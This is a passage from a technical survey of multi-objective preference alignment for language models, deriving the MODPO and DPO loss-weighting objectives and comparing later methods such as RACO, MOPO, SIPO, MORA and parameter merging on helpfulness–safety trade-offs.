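Zhou and colleagues call this DPO loss weighting and use it as a baseline. It needs no reward model and hardly any new code. Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch from each dataset and updates the model using the gradient of the weighted sum.

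If every objective labels the same pair of answers, the total loss on that pair is smallest when

$$\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that an annotator judging objective $i$ prefers $y_1$. This is the vote-share formula for pooled DPO, with objectives in place of user types. Loss weighting therefore shares pooled DPO's insensitivity to strong preferences.

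Many datasets contain only one label per objective for each pair. If the helpfulness label favours $y_1$ and the safety label favours $y_2$, the loss on that pair is smallest at an implicit reward gap of $\ln(w_1/w_2)$. The gap is 0 for $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and 1.39 for $w = (0.8, 0.2)$, whether the safety problem is trivial or serious. A network can partly learn how serious a problem is from many similar pairs, because annotators label serious problems more consistently.

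Such conflicts are common. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different answers in 53.8% of BeaverTails pairs. On a conflicting pair, the gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions but cancel only when the gap is $\ln(w_1/w_2)$, so the paper's description of the losses as exact opposites is slightly too strong.

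When only one objective labels a pair, the trade-off vector does not directly change the best fit for that pair, because multiplying a loss by 0.2 does not move its minimum. The vector then matters only because all pairs share the network's parameters, so fitting the helpfulness pairs more closely can mean fitting the safety pairs less closely.

### Deriving the MODPO loss

MODPO starts from the combined reward $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$. The closed-form solution behind DPO holds for any reward function, so it holds for this one. If $\pi_w$ is the optimal policy for the combined reward, then

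$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_w(x)$$

Ordinary DPO would now need comparisons that follow the combined reward, but nobody has made any. Each annotator judged a single objective. MODPO therefore picks one dataset, $\mathcal{D}_k$, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for objective $k$ alone:

$$p_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

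The next step isolates $r_k$ in the first equation by moving the other objectives to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$:

$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_w(x)-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Substituting this expression into the preference model cancels $Z_w(x)$, just as in DPO. Replacing $\pi_w$ with the model under training and taking the negative log-likelihood of the choices in $\mathcal{D}_k$ gives the MODPO loss:

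$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-m\Big)\Big]$$

$$m=\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,\big(r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

(The subscript in $y_w$ stands for "winner" and has nothing to do with the trade-off vector.)

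The loss replaces DPO's factor $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$ and subtracts a margin $m$, which measures how far the other objectives favour the preferred answer. A positive margin means the implicit reward gap must be larger to explain the same label, so training pushes the preferred answer up further. A negative margin has the reverse effect. When $w_k = 1$, the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

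The true rewards in the margin are unknown, so MODPO uses estimates from margin reward models. Training has two stages. The first fits a reward model for each objective other than $k$, or uses a public one. The second trains a language model on $\mathcal{D}_k$ for each trade-off vector, reusing the same margin reward models.

Zhou and colleagues prove that subtracting a fixed margin does not restrict the preferences the model can fit. For any reward $r$ and any fixed function $g$, the optimal policy for $r+g$ has an implicit reward equal to $r+g$, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, so subtracting $g$ recovers $r$. With correct margin rewards and unlimited data, MODPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF on the combined reward.

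### One pair under both losses

One answer to the question about red wine on a carpet recommends a strong solvent that works well, but the answer does not mention the fumes. Another recommends a slower, safer method. The solvent answer is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on safety, so helpfulness annotators prefer it 73% of the time and safety annotators 12%. In this example, $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, $\beta = 0.1$, and MODPO uses the helpfulness comparisons.

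The combined reward gap is $0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times(-2) = -0.5$, and MODPO's optimum has exactly this implicit reward gap. The solvent answer, which the helpfulness annotators preferred, therefore loses probability relative to the other. If $d$ is the implicit reward gap, the term inside the logistic function is $(d + 1)/0.5$. At the start of training $d = 0$, so the loss predicts that helpfulness annotators will choose the solvent answer 88% of the time. This is too high, so training lowers $d$ to $-0.5$, where the prediction is 73%.

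Loss weighting uses labels from both objectives and averages their preference probabilities, 73.1% and 11.9%, to get 42.5%. The implicit reward gap is then $\ln(0.425/0.575) \approx -0.30$. Both methods favour the safer answer, but dividing the reward gap by $\beta$ magnifies the difference between the methods. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the solvent answer's probability falls to 0.7% under MODPO and 4.7% under loss weighting.

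The next table adds two more cases. The last two columns give the implicit reward gap at each method's optimum.

| Trade-off vector | Helpfulness gap | Safety gap | MODPO | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | −2 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | −20 | −9.50 | −0.55 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | +1 | −3 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

In the second case, a tenfold increase in the safety gap barely changes the result of loss weighting. In the third, the methods rank the two answers in opposite orders, and loss weighting favours the less safe answer even though that answer has the lower combined reward. This reversal cannot happen with two objectives and equal entries in $w$.

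MODPO's sensitivity to large gaps is useful only to the extent that the margin reward model estimates those gaps accurately. At a gap of 7, the worse answer wins about once in 1,100 comparisons, so it is hard to tell a gap of 7 from a gap of 20 with a dataset of ordinary size, and the model has to extrapolate.

### The original experiments

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks with 7-billion-parameter language models. The first task was safety alignment on 10,000 BeaverTails examples, whose prompts try to provoke harmful answers. They trained a harmlessness model with DPO, used its implicit reward as the margin, and then trained on the helpfulness comparisons with six trade-off vectors, ranging from all weight on harmlessness to all weight on helpfulness.

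They ran this experiment in two forms. In the synthetic form, two public reward models relabelled the comparisons and later scored the trained models, so the training labels and the evaluation followed the same standard. In the other, they kept the human labels and used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness because judging answers to harmful prompts broke GPT-4's content policy.

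The synthetic experiment compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF, loss weighting, "DPO soups" (which merge the parameters of separately trained models) and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws up to 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. MODPO's front was consistently better than the fronts from loss weighting and DPO soups, and at least as good as the one from multi-objective RLHF. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to discover through reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer.

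They also checked whether MODPO gained its rewards by moving further from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ it did not. At $\beta = 0.5$ its advantage over RLHF was larger but came with slightly more KL divergence. With human labels, MODPO also had a better Pareto front than RLHF when scored by the GPT judges.

The second task was long-form question answering with QA-Feedback, in which a model answers from passages of Wikipedia. Annotators had compared whole answers and also marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information. Zhou and colleagues paired overall preference with relevance, factuality and completeness in turn, using public reward models for the margins. MODPO produced better fronts than RLHF in all three combinations, especially for relevance and factuality. The reward models for those two objectives give each part of a sentence +1 or −1, and Zhou and colleagues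 suspect that such discrete rewards make reinforcement learning noisier.

These results are less independent than the safety results, because the same reward models both guided training and scored the answers. Some models trained mainly for factuality or completeness learned to copy passages from the source, which avoids errors but does not necessarily produce a good answer.

Copying also affected the experiments with three objectives. The first combined relevance, factuality and completeness, but a model could satisfy the last two by copying. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that replaced completeness with overall preference. MODPO's front dominated RLHF's in both experiments. Zhou and colleagues did not test more than three objectives or ask people to evaluate any of the models.

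The reduction in computation was clearer. Training one model for safety alignment took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF, while training one for question answering took 9.4 and 34.0 respectively. MODPO needed less than a third of the computation per model, mainly because it does not generate new answers during training.

### Later comparisons

MODPO has since become a standard baseline, with mixed results. Li and colleagues compared methods on BeaverTails and HelpSteer and found, like Zhou and colleagues, that MODPO generally beat loss weighting and DPO soups. It lost to a method that mixes the predictions of separately trained models during generation. MODPO's front also worsened as Li and colleagues raised the share of conflicting pairs in the training data from 0% to 90%. This decline does not follow from the derivation, since exact margins would handle conflicting pairs correctly.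 But when most pairs conflict, few training examples include an answer that is better on both objectives.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, compared MODPO with ordinary DPO trained on the pooled comparisons from all objectives. They used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and weighted the objectives equally. Automatic evaluators produced the scores below, and higher is better.

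| Task and measure | Before training | Pooled objectives | MODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: accuracy | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Maths: engagement | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| General questions: helpfulness | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| General questions: honesty | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Tutoring: accuracy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tutoring: engagement | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Conflicting labels: helpfulness | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
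| Conflicting labels: honesty | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

MODPO's advantage over pooling was small on maths and general questions, and in tutoring it made the model much less engaging than pooling did. Its largest advantage came on data in which the helpfulness and honesty labels disagreed, where pooling made the model far worse than before training and MODPO improved it slightly. Labels that cancel out would leave the model near its starting point, so averaging alone does not explain the decline. One possible cause is that DPO constrains only how probable one answer is relative to the other, so both can become less probable.

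In *COS-DPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared methods on ranking web search results for five objectives, and MODPO did worst. They measured each front by its hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that its models match or beat. With 11 trade-off vectors, MODPO had a hypervolume of 0.0013, compared with 0.0016 for loss weighting, and took almost twice as long to train. The models were small ranking networks trained with a version of DPO for whole lists, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it shows that MODPO's theoretical advantage over loss weighting does not guarantee a better front.

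Loss weighting itself has produced only small gains. In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) equally weighted four DPO losses for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model, and compared its answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The difference between its win rate and its loss rate improved by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points on each objective, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Most of the other methods in the study barely improved the model either, so the data or the cautious training settings may have left little room for improvement.

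Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, tested loss weighting on summaries, with quality and brevity as objectives. The two objectives favoured different summaries in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. When the trade-off vector gave them unequal weights, loss weighting generally improved the more important objective at the expense of the other. This is partly the intended effect of unequal weights. It is a fault only if another model could have improved both objectives, and Chen and colleagues found one by adjusting the gradients when they conflicted. They measured these improvements by the probabilities the models gave to existing summaries, not by judging new ones.

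### The cost of covering many trade-offs

Both loss weighting and MODPO fix the trade-off vector before training, so every new vector needs another training run and another copy of the model. A developer who has already settled on one trade-off needs only one run, but covering the whole range takes many. With entries in steps of 0.2, there are 6 possible vectors for two objectives, 21 for three and 126 for five. At MODPO's 4.0 GPU hours per model, training all 126 would take about 500 GPU hours, not counting the margin reward models.

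A model that receives the trade-off vector in its prompt does not need retraining when the trade-off changes. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained such a model with reinforcement learning in 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each vector.

Even an unlimited number of MODPO runs would miss models like Brisk in the earlier table, because the method relies on linear scalarisation. Zhou and colleagues list this among its limitations.

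### Errors in the margin

MODPO's result also depends on the accuracy of the margin reward models. If such a model misjudges a safety gap by 1, MODPO's implicit reward gap shifts by $w_{\text{safety}}$. In the carpet example the shift is 0.5, which at $\beta = 0.1$ changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 150.

Errors in a reward model's scale change the trade-off between objectives. If the safety model's reward gaps are all twice their true size, a developer who sets $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ gets a model that weights safety twice as heavily as helpfulness. This is a particular risk with borrowed reward models, whose scores need not be on the Bradley–Terry scale. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit reward models can distort the preferences a user has specified, and scale errors are one way this can happen.

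Zhou and colleagues tried three versions of the method, varying which objective supplied the margin and whether the margin came from a DPO model's implicit reward or from a separately trained reward model. None was consistently better than the others. This suggests that the method works about equally well with different designs, but all three versions used margin models trained for the task.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, consider the extra models too resource-intensive and go back to adding losses together. Their method puts each objective and its score into the prompt, so the objectives no longer compete over exactly the same prompt. It also removes the reference model, using the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. But it samples the weights on the losses from a distribution based on the language model's token probabilities, so the balance reflects how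 confidently the model predicts the text, which may not match anyone's priorities.

### When the chosen objective hardly matters

The factor $1/w_k$ grows without limit as $w_k$ approaches zero, and the loss is undefined at $w_k = 0$. Suppose the comparisons in the carpet example are still labelled for helpfulness, but $w = (0.01, 0.99)$. The optimal implicit reward gap is −1.97, at which the loss correctly predicts that helpfulness annotators choose the solvent answer 73% of the time. At −1.98 the prediction is 50%. A change of 0.01 in the gap thus changes the prediction as much as a change of 1 would in ordinary DPO, and a label that contradicts the prediction can produce a gradient up to 100 times as large.

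In the safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem at $w_k = 0$ by using the harmlessness model from the first stage as the final model. In their two-objective question-answering runs, the smallest $w_k$ was 0.1. A developer with comparisons for every objective could also choose the one with the largest weight as $k$. With $n$ objectives, that weight is at least $1/n$, so the factor $1/w_k$ never exceeds $n$. This requires margin reward models for all the other objectives.

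Another solution is to train on random labels, which Zhou and colleagues introduced for cases with no preference data. Random labels carry no information about which answer is better, so they act as a dummy objective whose reward gap is always zero. All the real objectives go into the margin, and the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\sum_i w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

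Since each answer wins half the time, the loss is smallest when the implicit reward gap equals the combined reward gap, which is −0.5 in the original carpet example. The loss doesn't divide by any entry of $w$, so it works for every trade-off vector. Zhou and colleagues used it to combine relevance, factuality and completeness. However, the method needs a separate reward model for every objective, which DPO was designed to avoid.

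## What can be done when objectives conflict during training?

Loss weighting and MODPO both fix the proportions of the objectives in advance and leave the optimiser to deal with any conflict. The optimiser has least room on a pair of answers that two objectives label in opposite ways. Write $s$ for the implicit reward gap $\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$. If helpfulness favours $y_1$ and safety favours $y_2$, the gradients of the two DPO losses on this pair are

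$$g_{\text{help}} = -\sigma(-s)\,\nabla_\theta s, \qquad g_{\text{safe}} = \sigma(s)\,\nabla_\theta s$$

When two objectives label a pair in opposite ways, the gradients of their losses are multiples of the same vector with opposite signs, so any small parameter change that lowers one loss raises the other. Such pairs still carry information. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a paper on choosing which comparisons to label, points out that the policy can never agree with both labels, so at least one always leaves an error to learn from.

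With several preference pairs, training can sometimes lower both objectives' losses even if the objectives disagree on every pair. Chen and colleagues describe a toy case with two prompts and completely opposed labels. The first objective's margin (the log-probability of its preferred answer minus that of the other) is 0 on one prompt and −0.5 on the other, and the second objective's margins are 0 and 0.5. With $\beta = 4$ and a uniform reference model, the average losses are 1.41 and 0.41. Changing the margins to −0.25 for the first objective and 0.25 for the second on both prompts lowers the losses to 1.31 and 0.31. Because the DPO loss is convex, an uneven compromise gives both objectives a higher loss than an even one with the same average margins.

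### Finding a direction that helps every objective

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of its two losses are $g_1 = (4, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. A training step subtracts a small multiple of some vector $d$ from the parameters, and loss $i$ then falls at the rate $g_i \cdot d$. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, and here it is −3. Loss weighting with equal proportions uses $d = (1.5, 1)$, so loss 1 falls at a rate of 7 but loss 2 rises at a rate of 0.5. Using $d = (0, 1)$ instead would lower both losses.

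The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds that direction. At each step it looks for the shortest vector among all the averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,g_i\Big\| \quad \text{with } c_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i c_i = 1$$

For two conflicting gradients, $c_1 = (\|g_2\|^2 - g_1\cdot g_2)/\|g_1-g_2\|^2$, which is 0.2 in the example. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step improves every objective, and the model is called Pareto-critical. Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto-critical, but so are some models that are not on it.

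MGDA does not take a trade-off vector as input. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) notes that such methods look for some Pareto-critical point without determining which trade-off it represents. MGDA is also sensitive to gradient size. When the model has almost satisfied an objective, that objective's gradient is tiny, so the shortest weighted average of the gradients consists almost entirely of that gradient and training stalls.

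Vári-Kakas and colleagues designed MGDA-Decoupled (April 2026) to fix the stalling. It divides each objective's gradient by that objective's loss before computing the coefficients, then applies those coefficients to the original gradients. An objective with a large loss and a small gradient is probably far from its optimum, so it gets a larger coefficient. In a two-parameter test where both objectives shared an optimum, MGDA-Decoupled came close to it in 265 steps and equal weighting in 1,201, while plain MGDA never reached it.

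The change removes MGDA's guarantee of a shared descent direction, although the paper describes the result as one. If loss 1 in the example above is three times loss 2, the coefficients are 0.51 and 0.49. The update is then close to the plain average, and loss 2 rises.

The tests on language models used the same set-up as the loss-weighting tests, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as a second model beside Gemma. The data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four rated answers each, and GPT-4o was the judge. On overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled improved Gemma's net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain among the five methods. It improved Qwen's by 4.7 points. On the individual objectives, it beat equal weighting by only 0.3 to 1.4 points.

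Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that UltraFeedback may contain little conflict to resolve. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) supports that explanation. It measured the angle between the DPO gradients of successive objectives and found it was about 90° on both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so the objectives barely opposed each other.

### Keeping the user's trade-off

Reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives (RACO), which Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, keeps the trade-off vector. Each step works as follows:

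1. Compute the weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, as in loss weighting.
2. Find the mixture $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$ that minimises $G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. This mixture tends to emphasise the objective that $g_0$ serves worst.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that exceeds $w_i$ to $w_i$.
4. Rescale the mixture to length $c\,\|g_0\|$ and add it to $g_0$.

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. Without the third step, the method is the same as an older one called conflict-averse gradient descent. The table shows the result of applying each method to the two example gradients, using equal proportions for methods that take a trade-off vector.

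| Method | Update | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | (1.50, 1.00) | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| MGDA | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, loss 1 three times loss 2 | (1.55, 1.00) | 7.2 | −0.5 |
| RACO, c = 0.4 | (0.99, 1.51) | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The third step stops the correction from favouring an objective that the user cares little about, but it can make one objective worse when both could have improved. In the toy case with two prompts, Chen and colleagues set $w = (0.05, 0.95)$. One step of the older method lowered both losses slightly, to 1.39 and 0.39. One step of RACO lowered the second loss to 0.33 but raised the first to 1.51, a larger rise than under loss weighting.

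Chen and colleagues compared RACO with loss weighting and AMoPO, using models of 4 and 8 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Two judge models scored summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts for quality and faithfulness, and RACO had the best front with both Qwen and Llama. Results were mixed on BeaverTails, where GPT-5.1 was the judge. With most of the emphasis on harmlessness, RACO won 79% of comparisons with one baseline on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but only 43% with a baseline on the untuned one. The judge's instructions put harmlessness first, whereas RACO tended to give up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

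RACO's convergence theorem shows that any point where training settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, which is also where loss weighting settles. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about similar methods in reinforcement learning, which repair the updates but leave the linear target unchanged. After 100 steps in the toy case, loss weighting had a weighted loss of 0.20, almost exactly the minimum, and RACO had 0.22. RACO's advantage on real models must therefore come from the path it takes during training. That path can matter a great deal because a large network has many critical points and training stops early, but the theorem does not guarantee that RACO's path is better.

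### Setting floors instead of proportions

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, question whether anyone knows what a trade-off such as 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety means in practice. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective while keeping each of the others above a floor $b_k$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y\succ y')\big]\ge b_k$$

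Here $y$ is sampled from the policy and $y'$ from the distribution that produced the dataset's answers. The probability that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ is $p$ on the primary objective and $q_k$ on secondary objective $k$, and $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$ in DPO. Averaged over $y'$, each probability is a Borda count, so MOPO is as insensitive to strong preferences as pooled DPO.

To enforce the floors, MOPO gives each secondary objective a multiplier $\lambda_k$. Training raises the multiplier while the objective is below its floor and lowers it otherwise. For given multipliers, the best policy is proportional to

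$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[p(y\succ y')+\textstyle\sum_k\lambda_k\,q_k(y\succ y')\big]\Big)$$

The language model then learns to imitate this policy by training on the dataset's answers, with more weight on those whose probability should rise. Because the data give only noisy estimates of each $q_k$, MOPO applies the floors to deliberately pessimistic estimates.

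The floors apply to averages, so a policy can meet a safety floor and still give some very harmful answers. Agnihotri and colleagues also note that suitable values of $b_k$ are unknown in practice, so their algorithm resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. A developer who needs a fixed minimum level of safety would have to set that floor by hand.

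The experiments used five models, from phi-1.5 to Llama-3.1-8B, on an assistant task and a summarisation task. Public reward models scored the answers. The table gives normalised rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness on the assistant task. The methods RiC and PARM take a trade-off vector when the model generates an answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.47 |
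| PARM | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.47 |
| RiC | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.41 |
| MODPO | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.39 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs only | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.30 |

MOPO clearly outperformed MODPO on Llama, but PARM matched or beat MOPO on Mistral. With humour as a third objective, MOPO was more helpful and funnier than PARM but less harmless (0.17 against 0.23). The last row of the table is evidence against the simplest remedy, discarding every pair on which the objectives disagree.

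### Does linear scalarisation miss part of the Pareto front?

MOPO's optimal policy has the same form as under linear scalarisation, with the multipliers in place of a trade-off vector. Yet Agnihotri and colleagues motivate MOPO by arguing that linear scalarisation misses large parts of the Pareto front. Vári-Kakas and colleagues make the same common argument, as do Chen and colleagues.

The argument is wrong when all possible policies are allowed, because every point on the Pareto front then maximises the weighted sum for some trade-off vector. A policy's expected reward is an average over its answers, so a policy that follows $\pi_a$ with probability $t$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise scores $t$ times the score of $\pi_a$ plus $1-t$ times the score of $\pi_b$ on every objective. Every point on the line between two achievable scores is therefore achievable, which makes the achievable set convex.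 The result then follows from a standard theorem about convex sets. It still holds with a KL penalty, because a mixture's penalty is never greater than the weighted average of the two policies' penalties.

The imaginary model Brisk is no longer on the Pareto front once mixtures of Blunt and Balanced are included. It looked like a counterexample only because the table was limited to five fixed models.

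The same thing happens in the toy problem of Agnihotri and colleagues, in which a policy receives a number $x$ and outputs a number $y$ between 0 and 1. In one version, the two rewards vary with $y$ as $\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-y^2$. Moving the trade-off vector from one extreme to the other shifts the best output smoothly between 0 and 0.25, covering the entire front. In the other version, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$, and every weighted sum is largest at $y=0$ or $y=1$. Linear scalarisation skips the outputs in between, but this loses nothing because choosing randomly between 0 and 1 can give higher average rewards on both objectives. At $x=0$, for example, the output 0.5 scores 0.25 and −0.41, while a coin toss between 0 and 1 averages 0.50 and −0.35.

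Real training can still miss parts of the front. A network with limited capacity may be unable to represent the mixture of two policies, so the scores it can reach need not form a convex set. Optimisation can also stop too early. In the two-parameter test of Vári-Kakas and colleagues, the equally weighted loss had its minimum in exactly the right place, but optimisation needed 1,201 steps to reach it.

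A mixture may also have a good average on both objectives while being reckless on half its answers and overcautious on the rest, which few developers would want. If every answer has to be acceptable, average reward is the wrong measure. Developers can then change the reward, for instance by heavily penalising any answer below a minimum level of safety.

### Replacing the conflicting pairs

Another approach is to change the data rather than the loss. In the carpet example, an answer that recommends the strong solvent and tells the reader to open the windows might beat both original answers on both objectives. If such an answer replaces the winner in each comparison, the two objectives agree on which answer is better.

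Self-improvement towards Pareto optimality (SIPO), which Li and colleagues introduced in February 2025, has the model write these answers itself. The method first trains one DPO model per objective. It then samples new answers by mixing the models' predictions under several trade-off vectors, and prompts the models to criticise and revise each answer. It keeps a new answer only if every single-objective model and several merged ones give it a higher implicit reward than both original answers. Finally, it runs another round of DPO, with the new answer preferred to each of the originals.

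Li and colleagues compared methods on BeaverTails and HelpSteer, and SIPO had the best Pareto front on both datasets, ahead of MOD, the prediction-mixing method that had beaten MODPO. The tests mainly used a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, and the HelpSteer objectives were correctness and verbosity. On BeaverTails, SIPO raised the scores from public reward models by an average of 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

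On BeaverTails, the independent reward models rated the new answers much more harmless than the originals but about 12% less helpful than the answers that annotators had preferred for helpfulness. The method calls for answers that are better on both counts, but its filter, which uses implicit rewards from models trained on the same data, evidently let through some that were not. Filtering still mattered more than revision. Without it, SIPO on HelpSteer sometimes did worse than MOD. SIPO also brought no benefit when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs without conflict, which suggests that its gains come from resolving conflicts and not just from extra training.

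Li and colleagues obtained better Pareto fronts with fewer conflicting pairs, but these fronts were also narrower, so changing the trade-off vector changed the model's behaviour less. A model learns how to favour one objective over the other from the pairs on which the objectives conflict.

### Which conflicts are real?

A conflict between two answers is real if no answer to the prompt could beat both. Otherwise, it is an artefact of the candidates being compared. Conflict can also depend on how a developer defines an objective. Li and colleagues counted longer, more detailed answers as better and found conflicts in 17.9% of HelpSteer pairs across five objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez found a much higher rate for helpfulness and concision in the same dataset because they counted shorter answers as better.

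In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that sampling more candidate answers for training barely changed helpfulness. They drew 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. On prompts from a safety dataset, more than 30% of the answers got the lowest of five helpfulness scores at every sample size. The researchers then trained on pairs selected from these samples, mixing safety and helpfulness data. The trained models were over 99% harmless, but their helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 54% for all three sample sizes, compared with 68% when training on helpfulness alone.

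Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts limit how well answers can be both safe and helpful. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, the safe answers are refusals, and sampling more answers will not produce a helpful one. Their method, MORA, finds prompts on which the model's answers score badly for helpfulness and uses a language model to merge each with a second request of a different kind. The model being trained answers the merged prompts, and MORA pairs the best safe answer with the worst unsafe one for training.

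When 5,856 of these examples replaced the ordinary safety data, the Llama model scored 96.5% for harmlessness and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. The baseline with the highest harmlessness scored 95.0% and 69.1% on the same two measures, and MODPO scored 69.4% and 75.0%. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 merged ones. Helpfulness rose steadily to 73%, and harmlessness stayed above 97%.

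The evaluation measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on the general instructions of AlpacaEval. One policy can refuse the first set and answer the second well, because it can choose its answer to each prompt separately. The ceiling therefore came from training, which had taught the policy to refuse prompts that did not call for refusal. MORA reduces this over-refusal, but it does not make a helpful answer to a purely harmful request any safer. On those requests the objectives do conflict, and someone still has to decide which objective takes priority.

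## Can models trained on separate objectives be merged?

Parameter merging postpones the choice between objectives until after training. The developer trains one model per objective, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters (the numbers inside the network) in the proportions given by the trade-off vector:

$$\theta_w = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Once a model has been trained for each objective, averaging their weights in new proportions gives a new trade-off in seconds, without another training run. Five objectives need five runs, whereas MODPO would need 126 to cover every trade-off vector in steps of 0.2. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Rewarded soups* for models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. DPO soups, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline for MODPO, do the same with models trained by DPO.

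A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good models could easily produce a bad one. The exact optimum for the combined reward is a standard for judging the averaged model.

### The exact optimum is a product of policies

Let $\pi_i$ be the optimal policy for objective $i$ alone. If every objective uses the same $\beta$ and the same reference model, $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. Raising each policy to its share of $w$ and multiplying gives

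$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

The entries of $w$ sum to one, so rescaling the right-hand side gives the optimal policy for the combined reward. MODPO trains towards the same policy, but here it can be computed from the separate policies without further training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and extended it to penalties other than the KL divergence.

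Suppose two policies each choose among three answers, and the developer wants to weight them equally. The table compares the product of the two policies with a policy that picks one of them at random each time.

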